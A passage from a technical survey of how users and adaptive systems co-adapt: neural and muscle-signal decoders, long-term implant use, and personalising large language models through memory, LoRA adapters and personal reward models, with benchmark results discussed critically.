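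For example, a cursor decoder might have one parameter, an offset θ that it subtracts from the user's signal. The right offset is 0, the user's natural average at rest, but the decoder mistakenly starts at 4. The user sees the cursor drift and compensates by raising their resting signal by κ times the offset. Engineers then refit the offset to the new resting average, 4κ. With a squared loss, γ = β and ε = κ, so the condition is κ < 1. If κ = 0.5, the offset goes from 4 to 2 to 1. If the user overcompensates with κ = 1.5, it goes from 4 to 6 to 9.

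The case κ = 1 matters more in practice, because an experienced user may well cancel the drift completely. The cursor then stays still, refitting changes nothing, and the decoder looks perfect, but the user has to hold a muscle signal of 4 for as long as they use the device.

Slower updates don't help the user with κ = 1.5, because each smaller step still goes in the wrong direction. The penalty from hypothesis transfer, which keeps the decoder near its pretrained parameters, does help, because a penalty of strength μ raises γ from 1 to 1 + μ. The process then settles if κ < 1 + μ, although it may settle on the wrong offset if the pretrained one was wrong. The theorem requires a loss that curves upwards everywhere, which penalised linear decoders have but deep networks generally don't.

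Retraining may settle on a model that is not the best one. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, meaning it is the best model for the data it produces, though a different model might produce better data. Suppose a handwriting decoder reads joined-up writing badly, so people learn to write one slow letter at a time. Retraining then improves the decoder for slow letters, and nobody tries fast writing again. The stable and the best parameters differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L is how much the loss can change when the data move by one unit. If users barely react, the two are nearly the same.

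### What people can learn to produce

Early implant experiments relied on the user to adapt. Jose Carmena and colleagues (2003) and Karunesh Ganguly and Carmena (2009) showed that monkeys could learn to move a cursor with a fixed decoder. In the 2009 study, the neurons' activity settled into a stable pattern as the monkeys became skilled.

In 2014, Patrick Sadtler, Byron Yu and colleagues asked which activity patterns monkeys could learn. They recorded neurons in the motor cortex and found that the activity normally stayed within a small set of combinations, which they called the intrinsic manifold. They then changed how the decoder turned activity into cursor movement. The monkeys readily regained control when the new decoder matched patterns from the usual set to different movements, but were much less able to when it required patterns outside that set.

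A user with two swapped neurons has the easier problem, because they already produce both patterns and only need to use each one for the opposite direction. Even if the decoder is wrong 80% of the time, they could in principle compensate without recalibration. If the decoder instead needed two neurons to fire independently, but this user's always fired together, practice might not be enough, and engineers would then have to change the decoder.

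A recent Yale study reports the same contrast in people. According to Feedbagel's *Yale researchers develop brain-computer interface that aligns with natural neural pathways*, people quickly gained control of interfaces built around the natural geometry of their brain activity, but learned little or nothing when the interface was not built around it.

### Practice with a decoder that stays the same

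The Meta wristband tests cleanly measure how much users improved, because the decoders never changed. Kaifosh and Reardon gave each new user a practice block and two evaluation blocks.

| Task | People | Median in practice | Median in the better later block | Median with a conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a target by bending the wrist | 17 | 1.99 seconds | 1.51 seconds | 0.68 seconds (trackpad) |
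| Gestures completed per second | 24 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 1.45 (game controller) |
| Words per minute in handwriting | 20 | 16.8 | 20.9 | 25.1 (writing on a surface without a pen) |

Some of the gain came from the researchers' coaching, and some probably came from getting used to the task, since people also made wrong gestures when they used the game controller. A group that first practised the same task with another device would have separated these effects from learning the decoder.

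In terms of domain adaptation, these users moved the target domain towards the source. They found movements that resembled the training data, which reduced the covariate shift without new labels or parameters.

That is an argument for giving new users a zero-shot decoder even if it is less accurate than a calibrated one. Imagined movement is hard to practise without feedback, and Wimpff and colleagues point to people whose brain signals look promising in a screening test but who fail to produce the right signals when they imagine moving. A conventional EEG decoder first needs a recording session without real feedback. A decoder trained on other people can give feedback from the first trial, so learning starts sooner. Wimpff and colleagues tested on replayed recordings, so they could not measure how much sooner anyone would gain control.

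### Decoders that update while people learn

Madduri's (2024) University of Washington thesis, *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, treats the user and decoder as two players in a game. In the simplest version, the user multiplies the target position by a number E to produce a muscle signal, and the decoder multiplies that signal by D to place the cursor. Tracking is perfect when DE = 1. Each player minimizes the tracking error plus a penalty for effort, which is λ_E E² for the user and λ_D D² for the decoder.

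Each player repeatedly takes a small step that lowers its own cost. Without penalties, each step multiplies the error near a perfect solution by 1 − a − b, as in the two-learner model, where a and b are twice the players' learning rates. But E = 1 with D = 1 and E = 2 with D = ½ both track perfectly, so the updates don't favor either pair. Madduri calls this case unstable, although strictly a disturbance that moves the players from one perfect solution toward another neither grows nor fades.

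Penalties of ½ on both players fix this. Near the equilibrium, the two then settle independently, with their deviations multiplied by 1 − a and 1 − b at each update, so even a = b = 1.1 converges from a nearby start. The cursor becomes less accurate, however, because DE settles at ½ and the cursor covers only half the distance to the target. The model also predicts that the ratio E/D settles at √(λ_D/λ_E), so quadrupling the decoder's penalty should double the user's effort relative to the decoder's.

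Madduri tested these predictions on 14 people without known motor disorders. They followed a moving target with a cursor, which they controlled through 64 electrodes on the forearm, in 16 five-minute trials. The decoder started each trial from random parameters and updated at one of two speeds, with a high or a low effort penalty.

Everyone's muscle activity changed within trials. Tracking was better in the second half of the session than in the first, although the decoder conditions were the same, so the improvement must have come from the users, either from learning the interface or from getting used to the task. When the decoder updated quickly, tracking was worse throughout the trial and improved less, and the estimated mapping from users' errors to their muscle activity changed less. The model had predicted that the updating speed would matter, but the experiment tried only two speeds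 and the users' own learning rates were unknown. The result therefore can't show whether the fast decoder and its users overshot together or the decoder just fitted noise.

A higher decoder penalty lowered the decoder's effort and raised the users' effort, as predicted, without affecting tracking error. With a lower penalty, the cursor moved faster and people responded in different ways. Some reduced their effort and kept the same speed, some kept the same effort and went faster, and others did a little of both. The model has no term for preferred speed, so it can't predict which of these a given person will do.

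The team published the framework in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (Gillam, 2026) reports that Meta Reality Labs Research, whose laboratory built the wristband, helped fund it. Burden suggests using such decoders in rehabilitation to draw out muscle activity that is hard for a therapist to ask for.

*Feature Selection and Decoder Design for Closed-loop Neural Interface Learning* (2026), a later University of Washington thesis, combines continuous tracking with discrete choices and again finds that the decoder's settings govern how fast users learn.

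Waggoner (2026) argues in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* that claims about users' learning need care. Madduri and colleagues estimate the user's strategy by fitting a straight line from what the user sees to what the muscles do. The decoder affects what the user sees, so the fitted line can change even if the user's strategy doesn't. Suppose someone's muscle signal equals the tracking error but can't exceed 1 in either direction. The fitted slope is 1 when the errors are ±1, but ½ when a worse decoder makes them ±2, although the person is following the same rule.

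Waggoner proves the converse, that a user who keeps changing can produce the same estimates as one who never does. The remedy is to add small random changes to the decoder and see how the user responds, or to run longer experiments that don't keep restarting the decoder. His objection doesn't affect the finding that fast updates made tracking worse, whatever the users were learning, because the researchers measured tracking error directly.

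The trade-off between speed and noise also appears in *Model and experiments to optimize co-adaptation in a simplified myoelectric control system*. In its simulations, the computer altered the assumed pulling directions of the muscles. Small corrections led to slow and incomplete adaptation, while large ones were faster but amplified noise. After confirming this with participants, the researchers tested a correction size that varied over time. The two-learner model suggests starting with a large b, while the error is much bigger than the noise, and then reducing b.

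It is less settled whether the decoder should adapt at all. *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Merel, Pianto and colleagues, 2015) proves that, under its assumptions, co-adaptation can't beat the best fixed decoder combined with optimal learning by the user. But engineers would have to choose that decoder at the start by predicting how the user will learn. *Co-adaptive learning over a countable space* (2016) finds that, under mild assumptions, co-adaptation can outperform learning with a fixed decoder. Simulations in *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces* also favour co-adaptation over leaving all the learning to the user. These results needn't conflict, since a fixed decoder chosen without knowing the user may be far from the best one.

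### Recorded scores and live scores

A user who corrects errors as they happen can make a mediocre decoder useful. *Effect of User Practice on Prosthetic Finger Control* cites an earlier study of wrist control in which three algorithms differed significantly in accuracy on recorded muscle signals but performed about equally well when people used them live. Correlations between recorded and live performance were weak and mostly not significant. In another study it cites, disturbances such as noise seemed to affect live control less than they affected decoding of recorded signals.

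Handwriting results from the wristband also suggest that users adapt to the decoder. The decoder got about 8% of characters wrong on recordings of new people, but in the live test the median error was below 5% in both evaluation blocks. Feedback explains only some of this difference, because the live users had also practised and received coaching, and the 8% is an average over people rather than a median.

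Researchers therefore can't rank decoders reliably on recordings alone. *Federated Learning in Offline and Online EMG Decoding* (2025) reports two matched experiments on Madduri's tracking task, one using recordings from the original study and one in which the decoder updates while people use it. The people in the recordings were reacting to a different decoder, so only the live experiment tests how people react to the new one.

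For speech the difference is in the opposite direction. In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, the man with ALS reached 96.5% word accuracy when he silently mouthed prompted sentences. His everyday sentences averaged 10.7 words. At the prompted accuracy, about 68% of sentences that long would be decoded perfectly if word errors were independent, and more if errors clustered in a few sentences. The actual figure for his everyday sentences was 53.3%. Fatigue, topic, speaking rate and sentence length all affected accuracy, and he often ran several sentences together.

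The researchers describe their speech system as "quasi-open loop". Words appear after an estimated 160 to 240 milliseconds, and the final sentence appears about two seconds after the participant stops speaking. He can correct the text afterwards but, unlike a cursor's movement, he can hardly adjust a word while saying it. When the researchers replaced the speech decoder with a new design on day 600, they saw no temporary drop in performance, which they attribute to this weak feedback. The fixed-target assumption should therefore be a better approximation for his speech decoder than for a cursor decoder.

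### Learning, drift and nearly two years at home

Signals also change for reasons unrelated to feedback. Electrodes move, a disease progresses and people get tired. In the two-learner model, if such drift adds an error of δ per round, the error settles at δ/(a + b) instead of zero. For a user with a = 0.2, that is 3.3δ when b = 0.1 and δ when b = 0.8. Faster updates therefore reduce the error from drift, but they handle noise less well.

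Freezing the decoder gives a rough test of whether the user's learning or signal drift dominates. If errors then fall, the user is learning faster than the signals drift, and if they rise, the signals are drifting faster. Small random changes to the decoder, as Waggoner suggests, separate the two better, because a user who is learning will respond to them while moving electrodes will not.

The speech implant's decoder updated throughout, so its steady accuracy isn't enough to establish whether the signals stayed stable. When the researchers examined the signals directly, more than 90% of the electrodes on each array still picked up spikes after 19 months. They also measured how much each electrode's power rose or fell between rest and speech each day. On three of the four arrays, the patterns of change from days more than 18 months apart still had a cosine similarity above 0.6, where 1 means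 an identical pattern. The fourth array responded little to speech.

This shows that the same electrodes stayed active during speech, but not that their signals kept the same meaning. If power rises at most electrodes when the man speaks, even unrelated lists would be fairly similar. The comparison also doesn't test whether an electrode that once responded to "b" still does.

The researchers corrected for drift on several timescales. The software standardised every signal using the previous 5 to 20 sentences, which needs no labels. After five or six new sentences, it created an adjustment for that day. In the later decoder, this was a single learned vector that the network added to its input. The background fine-tuning then ran for up to 500 batches per session. Each batch mixed the current day's sentences with those from three randomly chosen earlier days to preserve what the decoder had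 learned.

This process can still shape its own training data, because an everyday sentence becomes a label only if the man confirms it. About a third of his everyday sentences remained wrong or only mostly correct, so they supplied no labels. A word the decoder regularly gets wrong is therefore less likely to appear in later training data. Prompted sentences and his own corrections reduce this effect, but the researchers don't report how large it is.

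The man made the largest change in behaviour when he switched from voicing his attempts to mouthing them. In tests with prompted sentences, voiced speech gave over 99% accuracy at 30.6 words per minute, and mouthed speech gave 96.5% at 49.7. The switch more than tripled his error rate but gave him about 58% more correct words per minute with less effort. Minimising error alone would have favoured the slower, more tiring strategy. Continued training let the decoder adapt to mouthed speech, and accuracy rose to 99.2% after the change of design.

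In another study, pacing the decoder's updates to match the user's learning led to a period when no updates were needed. Physics World reports that Ganguly and colleagues worked with a participant who had electrodes on the surface of his brain, and adjusted how fast the decoder's parameters changed from day to day as he learned. Once he was skilled, he used the decoder for 44 days without retraining, and his performance didn't decline. He also learned to click a virtual button without losing control of the cursor. This study and the speech implant study each involved one person, so they show that stable long-term control is possible, but not how often it happens.

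### When the fixed-target theory still holds

A bound for a fixed target still describes the trials that engineers recorded. What it can't describe is how the user will behave with the decoder they go on to build from those trials. Write P_h for the distribution of signals and intended outputs when the user works with decoder h. If engineers collected the trials with an old decoder h₀, the new decoder's error in use is at most

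(error of h on trials from P_h₀) + TV(P_h₀, P_h),

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. It is 0 if the user behaves exactly as before and 1 if nothing they do now could have happened before.

Collecting more labels under the old decoder makes the first term more precise but leaves the second untouched. This particularly affects prompted calibration without feedback, where h₀ is no decoder at all and the user's behaviour may change a lot once the cursor starts to move. If it does, the fitted decoder is the best one for the user's earlier behaviour. The change can help, as it did with the wristband, but no theorem for fixed targets predicts that.

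Slow updates keep the extra term small. Suppose a new decoder gets 10% of held-out trials wrong, and each update changes the user's distribution by at most 0.02. Its error in use is then at most 12%. After ten updates without fresh trials, the bound from the old recordings rises to 30%, so engineers need to keep collecting labelled trials. Everyday use can supply them if the user confirms or corrects the output.

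The decoder's updates must also be far enough apart for the user to adapt. With a fixed decoder, a user who removes 20% of the remaining error each round has removed 89% after ten rounds. A decoder that updates every ten rounds learns from behaviour that has nearly settled, so the two roughly take turns adapting. But by then the user may be hiding most of the decoder's error through extra effort, so engineers should track effort as well as accuracy.

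Slow updates don't work if the signals drift faster than the decoder updates. When someone takes a wristband off and puts it back on slightly rotated, the signals change at once, and slow updates would leave the decoder wrong for many rounds. In that case, it is better to make one large correction using a few labelled trials, then smaller updates once the user starts to adapt.

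## Adapting a large model to one person

Companies train a large language model on text from many people, then on ratings of its responses. Adapting the model to one person resembles calibrating a pretrained decoder, and the terms of domain adaptation apply with one change. The input x is the prompt and its context, which can include earlier conversation, attached files and stored notes about the person. The output y is the response. The change is that the target is any response this person would accept instead of a single correct output, because many different responses may be good. The error ε_T(f) is then the probability that the person would reject the model's response to one of their own prompts.

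The source domains are the people who wrote and rated the training data, and the target domain is the new user. A correction, a rating or a choice between two responses is a label. Prompts without any reaction from the user are unlabelled data.

Engineers learn less from a user accepting a large model's response than from a user accepting a decoder's output, because the response can affect other people. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that helps doctors write clinical notes. The patient never uses the model but bears the consequences of its mistakes. A doctor's approval is good evidence of what the doctor wants, but weaker evidence that the notes are correct.

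### An unusual voice

In recognition tasks, people express the same meaning in different forms, and someone else can check whether an answer is right. The clearest example is speech recognition, where two people who say the same word make different sounds, just as two people's pinches produce different muscle signals. Most of the difference between speakers should therefore be covariate shift, and labels are easy to collect because the user can read sentences aloud from a screen.

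In 2019, Joel Shor and colleagues at Google fine-tuned a speech recogniser for individual people with ALS and for people with accents. The personal models lowered the word error rate by 62% for the ALS group and 35% for the accented group. Five minutes of a person's speech was enough to get 71% of the improvement, and updating only some layers often worked better than updating all of them.

Jordan Green and colleagues published a larger test in 2021 of 432 people with disordered speech. Each person recorded at least 300 short phrases. The median word error rate was 31% for a recogniser trained on typical speech and 4.6% for the personal models, which also did better than expert human transcribers. The people with the most severe impairments gained the most.

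The quick improvement and the larger gain for atypical users both match what happens with decoders. But short phrases are easier to recognise than conversation, and a newer recogniser trained on more varied voices would probably leave less for calibration to correct.

### The same request, different answers

In preference tasks, two people can send identical prompts and want different responses. This is conditional shift, and only the user can supply the label.

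Suppose 60% of users want a short answer to some question and 40% want a long one. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) treats this choice as a game. If p is the share of users who prefer one response, a model that doesn't distinguish between users can satisfy at most max(p, 1 − p) of them, which is 60% here. Collecting ratings from a million more people would give a more precise estimate of that 60% but wouldn't raise the limit. A decoder has the same problem when half the users in its training population have swapped neurons.

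Unlike electrode signals, text can state what a user wants. If two users send the same prompt but one's context includes the line "prefers short answers", their inputs differ, and one fixed model can serve both. For two users who want opposite things, the joint error λ is 1 when the input is the prompt alone, but it can fall close to 0 when the input also includes each person's stated preference. Much of personalisation consists of adding information about the person to the input so that a shared model can use it.

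### Four ways to fit the model

The simplest method changes no parameters. Software stores facts about the person or their past conversations and adds some of them to the prompt, but a long profile can distract the model. In *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) have a language model rewrite the profile for each type of task. It follows written instructions, which another language model revises based on how well they worked. Across 39 pairings of a task with a model, the rewritten profile improved the score in 33, by 3.82 points on average, while keeping 22.8% of the original text.

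Engineers can instead fit an adapter for each person. They usually use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix W and adds a correction BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) reduces the number of parameters fitted to each person by giving user i the correction B W_i, where all users share B. Model editing, a related approach, changes a few weights to store one preference and tries to leave all other responses unchanged.

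Another method fits a personal reward model, which scores responses by how much this person would like them. Engineers can use the scores to train the language model, or have it write several responses and keep the best one. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes a common form of the reward:

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u.

Here e(x, y) is a list of numbers that represents the prompt and response, the K columns of V are reward directions that all users share, and w_u holds the weight user u gives each one. The probability that the user prefers one response to another is σ(reward of the first − reward of the second), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

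The remaining method trains a network across many users to turn a person's history directly into an adapter, with no fitting for the new person. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, use this approach in a system called LatentPersonal. A network averages the model's internal representations of the person's example conversations and converts the average into a code z_u of 16 numbers. These numbers scale 16 shared directions of change:

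ΔW_u = B diag(z_u) A.

The same 16 numbers apply in every layer that LoRA modifies. Computing them from one example takes 0.02 seconds, compared with 0.37 seconds to fine-tune a LoRA adapter.

The table compares how many numbers each method must determine for a new person, assuming one 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a rank-16 LoRA correction.

| What changes for the new person | Numbers to determine |
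|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | 0 |
| Weights on ten shared reward directions | 10 |
| LatentPersonal code | 16 |
| A personal W_i with a shared B | 65,536 |
| A whole LoRA adapter | 131,072 |
| The matrix itself | 16,777,216 |

### What ChatGPT stores

ChatGPT personalises its responses with stored text. According to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, users can switch on "saved memories", which are details they have asked ChatGPT to remember, and "chat history", which lets it draw on past conversations. If a user once mentioned liking Thai food, ChatGPT may suggest it when they ask about lunch.

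The two settings collect labels differently. OpenAI says ChatGPT originally saved memories only during a conversation and relied on strong cues such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". These memories tended to go out of date. In April 2025 the company added a process it calls dreaming, in which ChatGPT compiles memories from past chats in the background.

Text has an advantage over weights because the user can read and delete it. Deletion takes some work, though, because the same fact can be in the memory summary, a saved memory, an old chat, a file and a connected app, and OpenAI tells users to remove it from each one.

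One person's data can also become part of the source data for the next person. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, the company may use memories to improve its models for everyone unless the user turns this off, but it doesn't train on content from its Team and Enterprise customers.

### Invented users and real ones

Chen and colleagues tested LatentPersonal on four benchmarks. HiCUPID, PersonaMem and PIR use invented personas, while PRISM contains real participants' conversations and ratings. The test users didn't appear in training. Each supplied one to 16 example conversations, and the researchers scored the model on four others. A language model rated from 1 to 10 how well the content of each response suited the person, based on the person's history and a reference response.

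The table gives these scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on one benchmark with invented users and the one with real users.

| Method | HiCUPID, 1 example | HiCUPID, 8 examples | PRISM, 1 example | PRISM, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 3.85 | 5.52 | 4.11 | 5.84 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 5.57 | 6.26 | 4.05 | 5.23 |
| PPlug (a learned user representation) | 5.15 | 5.95 | 4.11 | 5.54 |
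| Profile-to-PEFT (a network that outputs an adapter) | 5.64 | 6.17 | 4.15 | 5.68 |
| LatentPersonal | 5.95 | 6.24 | 4.28 | 5.79 |

Without personalisation, the model scored 3.57 on HiCUPID and 4.18 on PRISM. One example raised LatentPersonal's score by 2.38 points on HiCUPID, where the users are invented, and by 0.10 on PRISM, where they are real. On PRISM, the other four methods scored slightly below the unadapted model after one example. With eight examples, placing them in the prompt gave the highest score.

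A likely reason is that a language model builds an invented user from a short description, and one conversation can reveal much of that description. A real person's wishes vary in more ways and depend more on the topic. The two datasets also differ in other respects, such as the kinds of conversation they contain, so the comparison doesn't isolate this cause.

LatentPersonal's judge score on PRISM rose from 4.28 with one example to 5.79 with eight, but its word overlap with the reference response didn't increase. The judge sees the user's history, so if that history is longer when there are more examples, the score may have risen partly because the judge had more to match the response against.

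### When a few examples are enough

The theory of multitask learning predicts that a few labels are enough only if people differ along a few directions that earlier users have already revealed. Chen and colleagues tested codes of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 numbers on HiCUPID. With one example, the 4-number code scored 6.12 and the 64-number code scored 6.10. Four directions were therefore enough for these users, but the users were all invented, and a generator that works from a limited set of traits would produce this result.

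*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reports similar evidence from PRISM. It compared a reward model with shared directions, a single reward model for everyone and a separate model for each person. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, the model with shared directions predicted that user's choices 10–15% better than the single model. The separate models did poorly because they couldn't use what users have in common.

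A few answers can help for the same reason that a few labelled trials can identify a user with swapped neurons. If two responses differ only in length and a user picks the one that suits them 88% of the time, the majority of three such choices matches their preference 96% of the time. But a choice between two responses of the same length reveals nothing about whether the user prefers brevity, so engineers need to choose which comparisons to show.

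Earlier users must also have differed in the preferences the model needs to tell apart. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) studies when preference data can identify the shared reward directions, and finds that this depends on the diversity of users. If every earlier user liked answers that were both short and formal, we can't tell from their choices whether they valued brevity, formality or both. The pooled data then wouldn't show how to adapt to a new user who wants short, informal answers.

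The form of the weights adds another limit. *LoRe* (2025) keeps a set of basis reward functions fixed and fits only the new user's weights on them, which can't be negative and must add up to 1. If a user wants the opposite of what one basis function rewards, another basis function must already reward it, whereas hypothesis transfer can reverse a pretrained predictor by giving it a negative weight.

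### Another person's settings

A model fitted to one person should serve others worse than an average model does. Chen and colleagues tested this on HiCUPID by swapping the codes. The table gives the results with one example, where word overlap is ROUGE-1, a measure of how many words the response shares with the reference.

| What the model received | Word overlap | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.161 | 3.57 |
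| A shared adapter with no personal code | 0.371 | 5.38 |
| The average code of the training users | 0.379 | 5.64 |
| Another test user's code | 0.337 | 5.48 |
| The person's own code | 0.416 | 5.95 |

Compared with the average code, the person's own code improved word overlap by 0.037, and someone else's reduced it by 0.042. The shrinkage model predicts that a code harms a stranger's results as much as it improves its owner's, and the two effects were nearly equal for the wristband decoder. The judge's scores fit this prediction less well, with a benefit of 0.31 and a harm of 0.16.

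Shrinkage also predicts that the harm grows as the other person supplies more examples, because the settings move further from the average. When the examples came from another user's code, word overlap did fall, from 0.337 with one example to 0.308 with eight. But shrinkage also predicts that overlap should rise over the same range when the examples come from the person's own code, and it stayed at 0.416.

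The shared adapter, which is not specific to the individual, accounts for 1.81 of the 2.38 points gained over the unadapted model, or about three quarters. That gain probably came from learning the style of the benchmark's reference responses. A study that compares a personalised model only with the original model will therefore overstate the value of personalisation. The fair baseline is a model trained on the same pool without any information about the test person.

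### Small changes and strong penalties

Updating few parameters should be safer when examples are scarce. On PRISM, fine-tuning a whole LoRA adapter on one example lowered the judge's score from 4.18 to 4.05. On HiCUPID, LatentPersonal led LoRA fine-tuning by 0.38 points with one example, but the two were level by eight examples. With 16, LoRA led by 0.11, which is well within the uncertainty of these scores. Decoders show a similar crossover between small and large updates.

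Limiting the code to 16 numbers wasn't enough on its own. Chen and colleagues also penalised codes during training for containing too much detail about the particular examples. Without this penalty, the one-example score fell from 5.95 to 4.57 and didn't recover with more examples.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization*, tested a penalty on a full set of LoRA parameters. Their "domains" are conversation topics such as finance or food, so they study how well a model that has a person's history on some topics adapts to the same person on a new one. They start from LoRA parameters θ₀ that earlier training chose because a few steps from them work well. They then minimise the loss on the new examples plus a penalty for moving away from θ₀, with strength

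γ = (1 + αH)/K,

where K is the number of examples, H measures how uncertain the model is about the person's responses, and α is a constant. The division by K is the same rule that shrinkage gives for calibration trials.

Wang and colleagues take the division by K from a theorem about randomised predictors. With probability at least 1 − δ, the theorem limits the error on future conversations to the error on the examples plus

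√((KL + ln((K + 1)/δ)) / 2K),

where KL measures how far the parameters have moved from θ₀. With five examples and δ = 0.05, this term is 0.69 even if the parameters haven't moved at all. The bound is therefore too loose to guarantee anything useful, like the bounds for decoders, and the rule needs support from experiments.

The experiments support this. They measure the win rate, which is the share of cases in which an automated evaluator preferred the model's response to a reference response. With five examples on each new HiCUPID topic, the full method averaged 73.2%. Removing the division by K lowered the average to 69.6%, the largest drop from removing any single part of the method. Plain fine-tuning reached 42.6% on familiar topics and 27.9% on new ones.

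The method lost about six points when moving from familiar to new topics, compared with 11.4 for the best rival. On average, one example from a new topic raised the win rate from 54.7% to 66.9%. The method also did better than its rivals on LaMP-QA, which uses questions that real people posted online. It won 69.9% of comparisons on parenting questions, while the next best method won 59.6%. So this evidence doesn't depend entirely on invented users, although an automated evaluator still judged the comparisons.

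Fitting to one person can also damage abilities that everyone needs. In *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a reward model on individual users' choices and then tested it on safety and reasoning. On two datasets, it predicted the users' choices much better but became clearly worse at both. On a third, where users differed little, neither changed much. The researchers call the damage a "personalization tax". Fine-tuning can distort a decoder's shared layers in a similar way.

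Model editing limits the change more directly. *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who mentions a shellfish allergy early in a conversation. A model relying only on the conversation recommended oysters later on, while the edited model kept to dishes without shellfish. But ROME, a popular editing method, worked well only on direct questions and failed when the researchers rephrased the question or left the preference implicit. The preferences came from synthetic conversations, and some questions, such as "What's my hobby?", test memory more than judgement.

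### Finding preferences in conversation

Unlabelled activity should reveal little about someone's preferences, since two people can type the same prompts and want different things. But the boundary between labelled and unlabelled data is less clear for language models than for neural recordings. A prompt that mentions a peanut allergy contains a label, and one that complains about last night's restaurant contains part of one.

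*Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models extract such labels. Its benchmark, RealPref, has 100 synthetic users with 13 preferences each. A language model wrote the users' life stories and conversations, and expressed each of ten original preferences in four ways. These range from a direct statement to evidence spread over several conversations, such as an account of a bad experience that draws no conclusion from it. The researchers then asked the model being tested an open question to which the preference was relevant, and another language model scored the answer.

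Scores fell both as the preferences became less explicit and as the researchers added unrelated conversation, up to about 142,000 tokens (pieces of words). At the same total length, moving the unrelated conversation to the end, between the preference and the question, lowered scores further. The GPT-5 models declined most steeply, probably because the others made little use of the preferences to begin with. The tests cover seven models, and stronger ones have appeared since.

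Adding one sentence that reminded the model to review the user's preferences helped about as much as more elaborate methods, as long as the history wasn't too long for the model. In longer histories, retrieving the five past turns most similar to the question worked better. These failures differ from those of decoders because the model didn't use labelled examples that were already in the input, so collecting more labels would not solve the problem.

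Each user's remaining three preferences follow from the original ones but never appear in the conversation. For example, someone who buys cruelty-free cosmetics for environmental reasons may also want natural cleaning products. Models did worse on these unstated preferences. In domain adaptation terms, the models had labels for some of a person's inputs and had to extend them to others. The same problem arises when a decoder is calibrated on three directions of movement and the user needs eight.

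Scores also depend on the test format. Models scored well above chance on multiple-choice questions, but they could often find the right answer by picking the option that differed from the rest. When they saw one option at a time and had to judge whether it suited the user, their scores fell much closer to chance.

RealPref doesn't measure how much prompts alone reveal, because its users also react to advice and describe their experiences. A direct test would remove every stated preference and reaction from a person's history, then compare the result with having no history. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues ran that comparison.

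### People whom the shared model serves badly

Atypical users should gain most from personalisation. In the simplest preference case, 80% of people want one answer and 20% want another, so the best shared model gives everyone the majority's answer. Perfect personalisation then raises the share of satisfied people from 80% to 100%, and the whole gain goes to the minority.

The speech results confirm the pattern for recognition, but the experiments described here don't settle whether it holds for preference. Chen and colleagues average the scores for each test user and then average across users, so their results don't show which users gained. Kaifosh and Reardon showed how to test the prediction for decoders by comparing each person's error before calibration with their improvement. A similar analysis of PRISM would need only a score for each participant with and without personalisation.

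The larger gap is that none of these language-model experiments followed real people using a personalised assistant for weeks or months. Language models generated the histories in HiCUPID and RealPref, and the composite users in the profile-trimming study by Liu and colleagues each combine two users' histories. PRISM has real participants, but its data record what they wanted at the time, not how they responded to a model adapted to them. Decoder studies have small samples, but they include a man who has used one system at home for nearly two years.

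### Assisting someone who is steering

In shared autonomy, an AI system helps a person control a cursor, vehicle or robot. The system has to recognize where the operator wants to go, which has a right answer, and decide how much of the steering to take over, which depends on the operator's preferences.

A simple version blends two velocities:

v = (1 − g) v_operator + g v_assistant,

where g is the assistant's share of control. If the assistant infers the right target, a larger g makes the movement faster and straighter. If it infers the opposite target and both pull at the same speed, the cursor stops at g = 0.5 and goes to the wrong place at any larger value.

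Personal data can improve the inference, just as knowing how often a person makes each gesture improves a decoder's guesses. If an operator usually chooses target A, the assistant can steer towards A when the signal is ambiguous. This usually helps, but it makes target B harder to reach when the operator wants B, and a larger g makes the mistake harder to correct.

In 2025, Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues added AI copilots to a brain–computer interface that reads EEG. With a copilot, a participant with paralysis hit targets with a cursor at 3.9 times the rate he or she managed without it, and could move blocks to chosen places with a robotic arm only with the copilot's help. The gain probably came mostly from information about the task, such as where targets and blocks could be, rather than from better knowledge of the operator. The result shows that assistance can make up for a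 weak decoder, but not how much assistance a particular operator would want.

Malcolm, Uribe and Yamagami (2025), in *Federated Learning in Open- and Closed-Loop EMG Decoding*, tested whether an operator does better with a personal decoder or one tied to other people's. Sixteen people steered a cursor with the muscles of one forearm, in the tracking task that Madduri's group had used. For the personal decoder, the computer started afresh with each person and refitted the weights every 20 seconds. The alternative used federated learning, in which people share model weights instead of raw recordings. After each update, the computer averaged the person's decoder with a global one.

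The federated decoders had lower error on recordings from the earlier study, but the personal decoder did much better in live use, with a velocity error 47.7 centimetres per second lower on average. This is partly because the personal decoder had only 128 weights to fit, and 20 seconds of signal provide about 1,200 time steps.

The live result doesn't show that other people's data are useless. Only one person could take part at a time, so the researchers had to change the federated method. Its decoders ended up very close to where they started, and a penalty that holds a decoder too near the pool has the same effect. Starting the personal decoder from the pool's weights made no detectable difference. This is expected, because each update keeps at most three quarters of the previous decoder, so at most about 1% of the starting weights remains after 15 updates.

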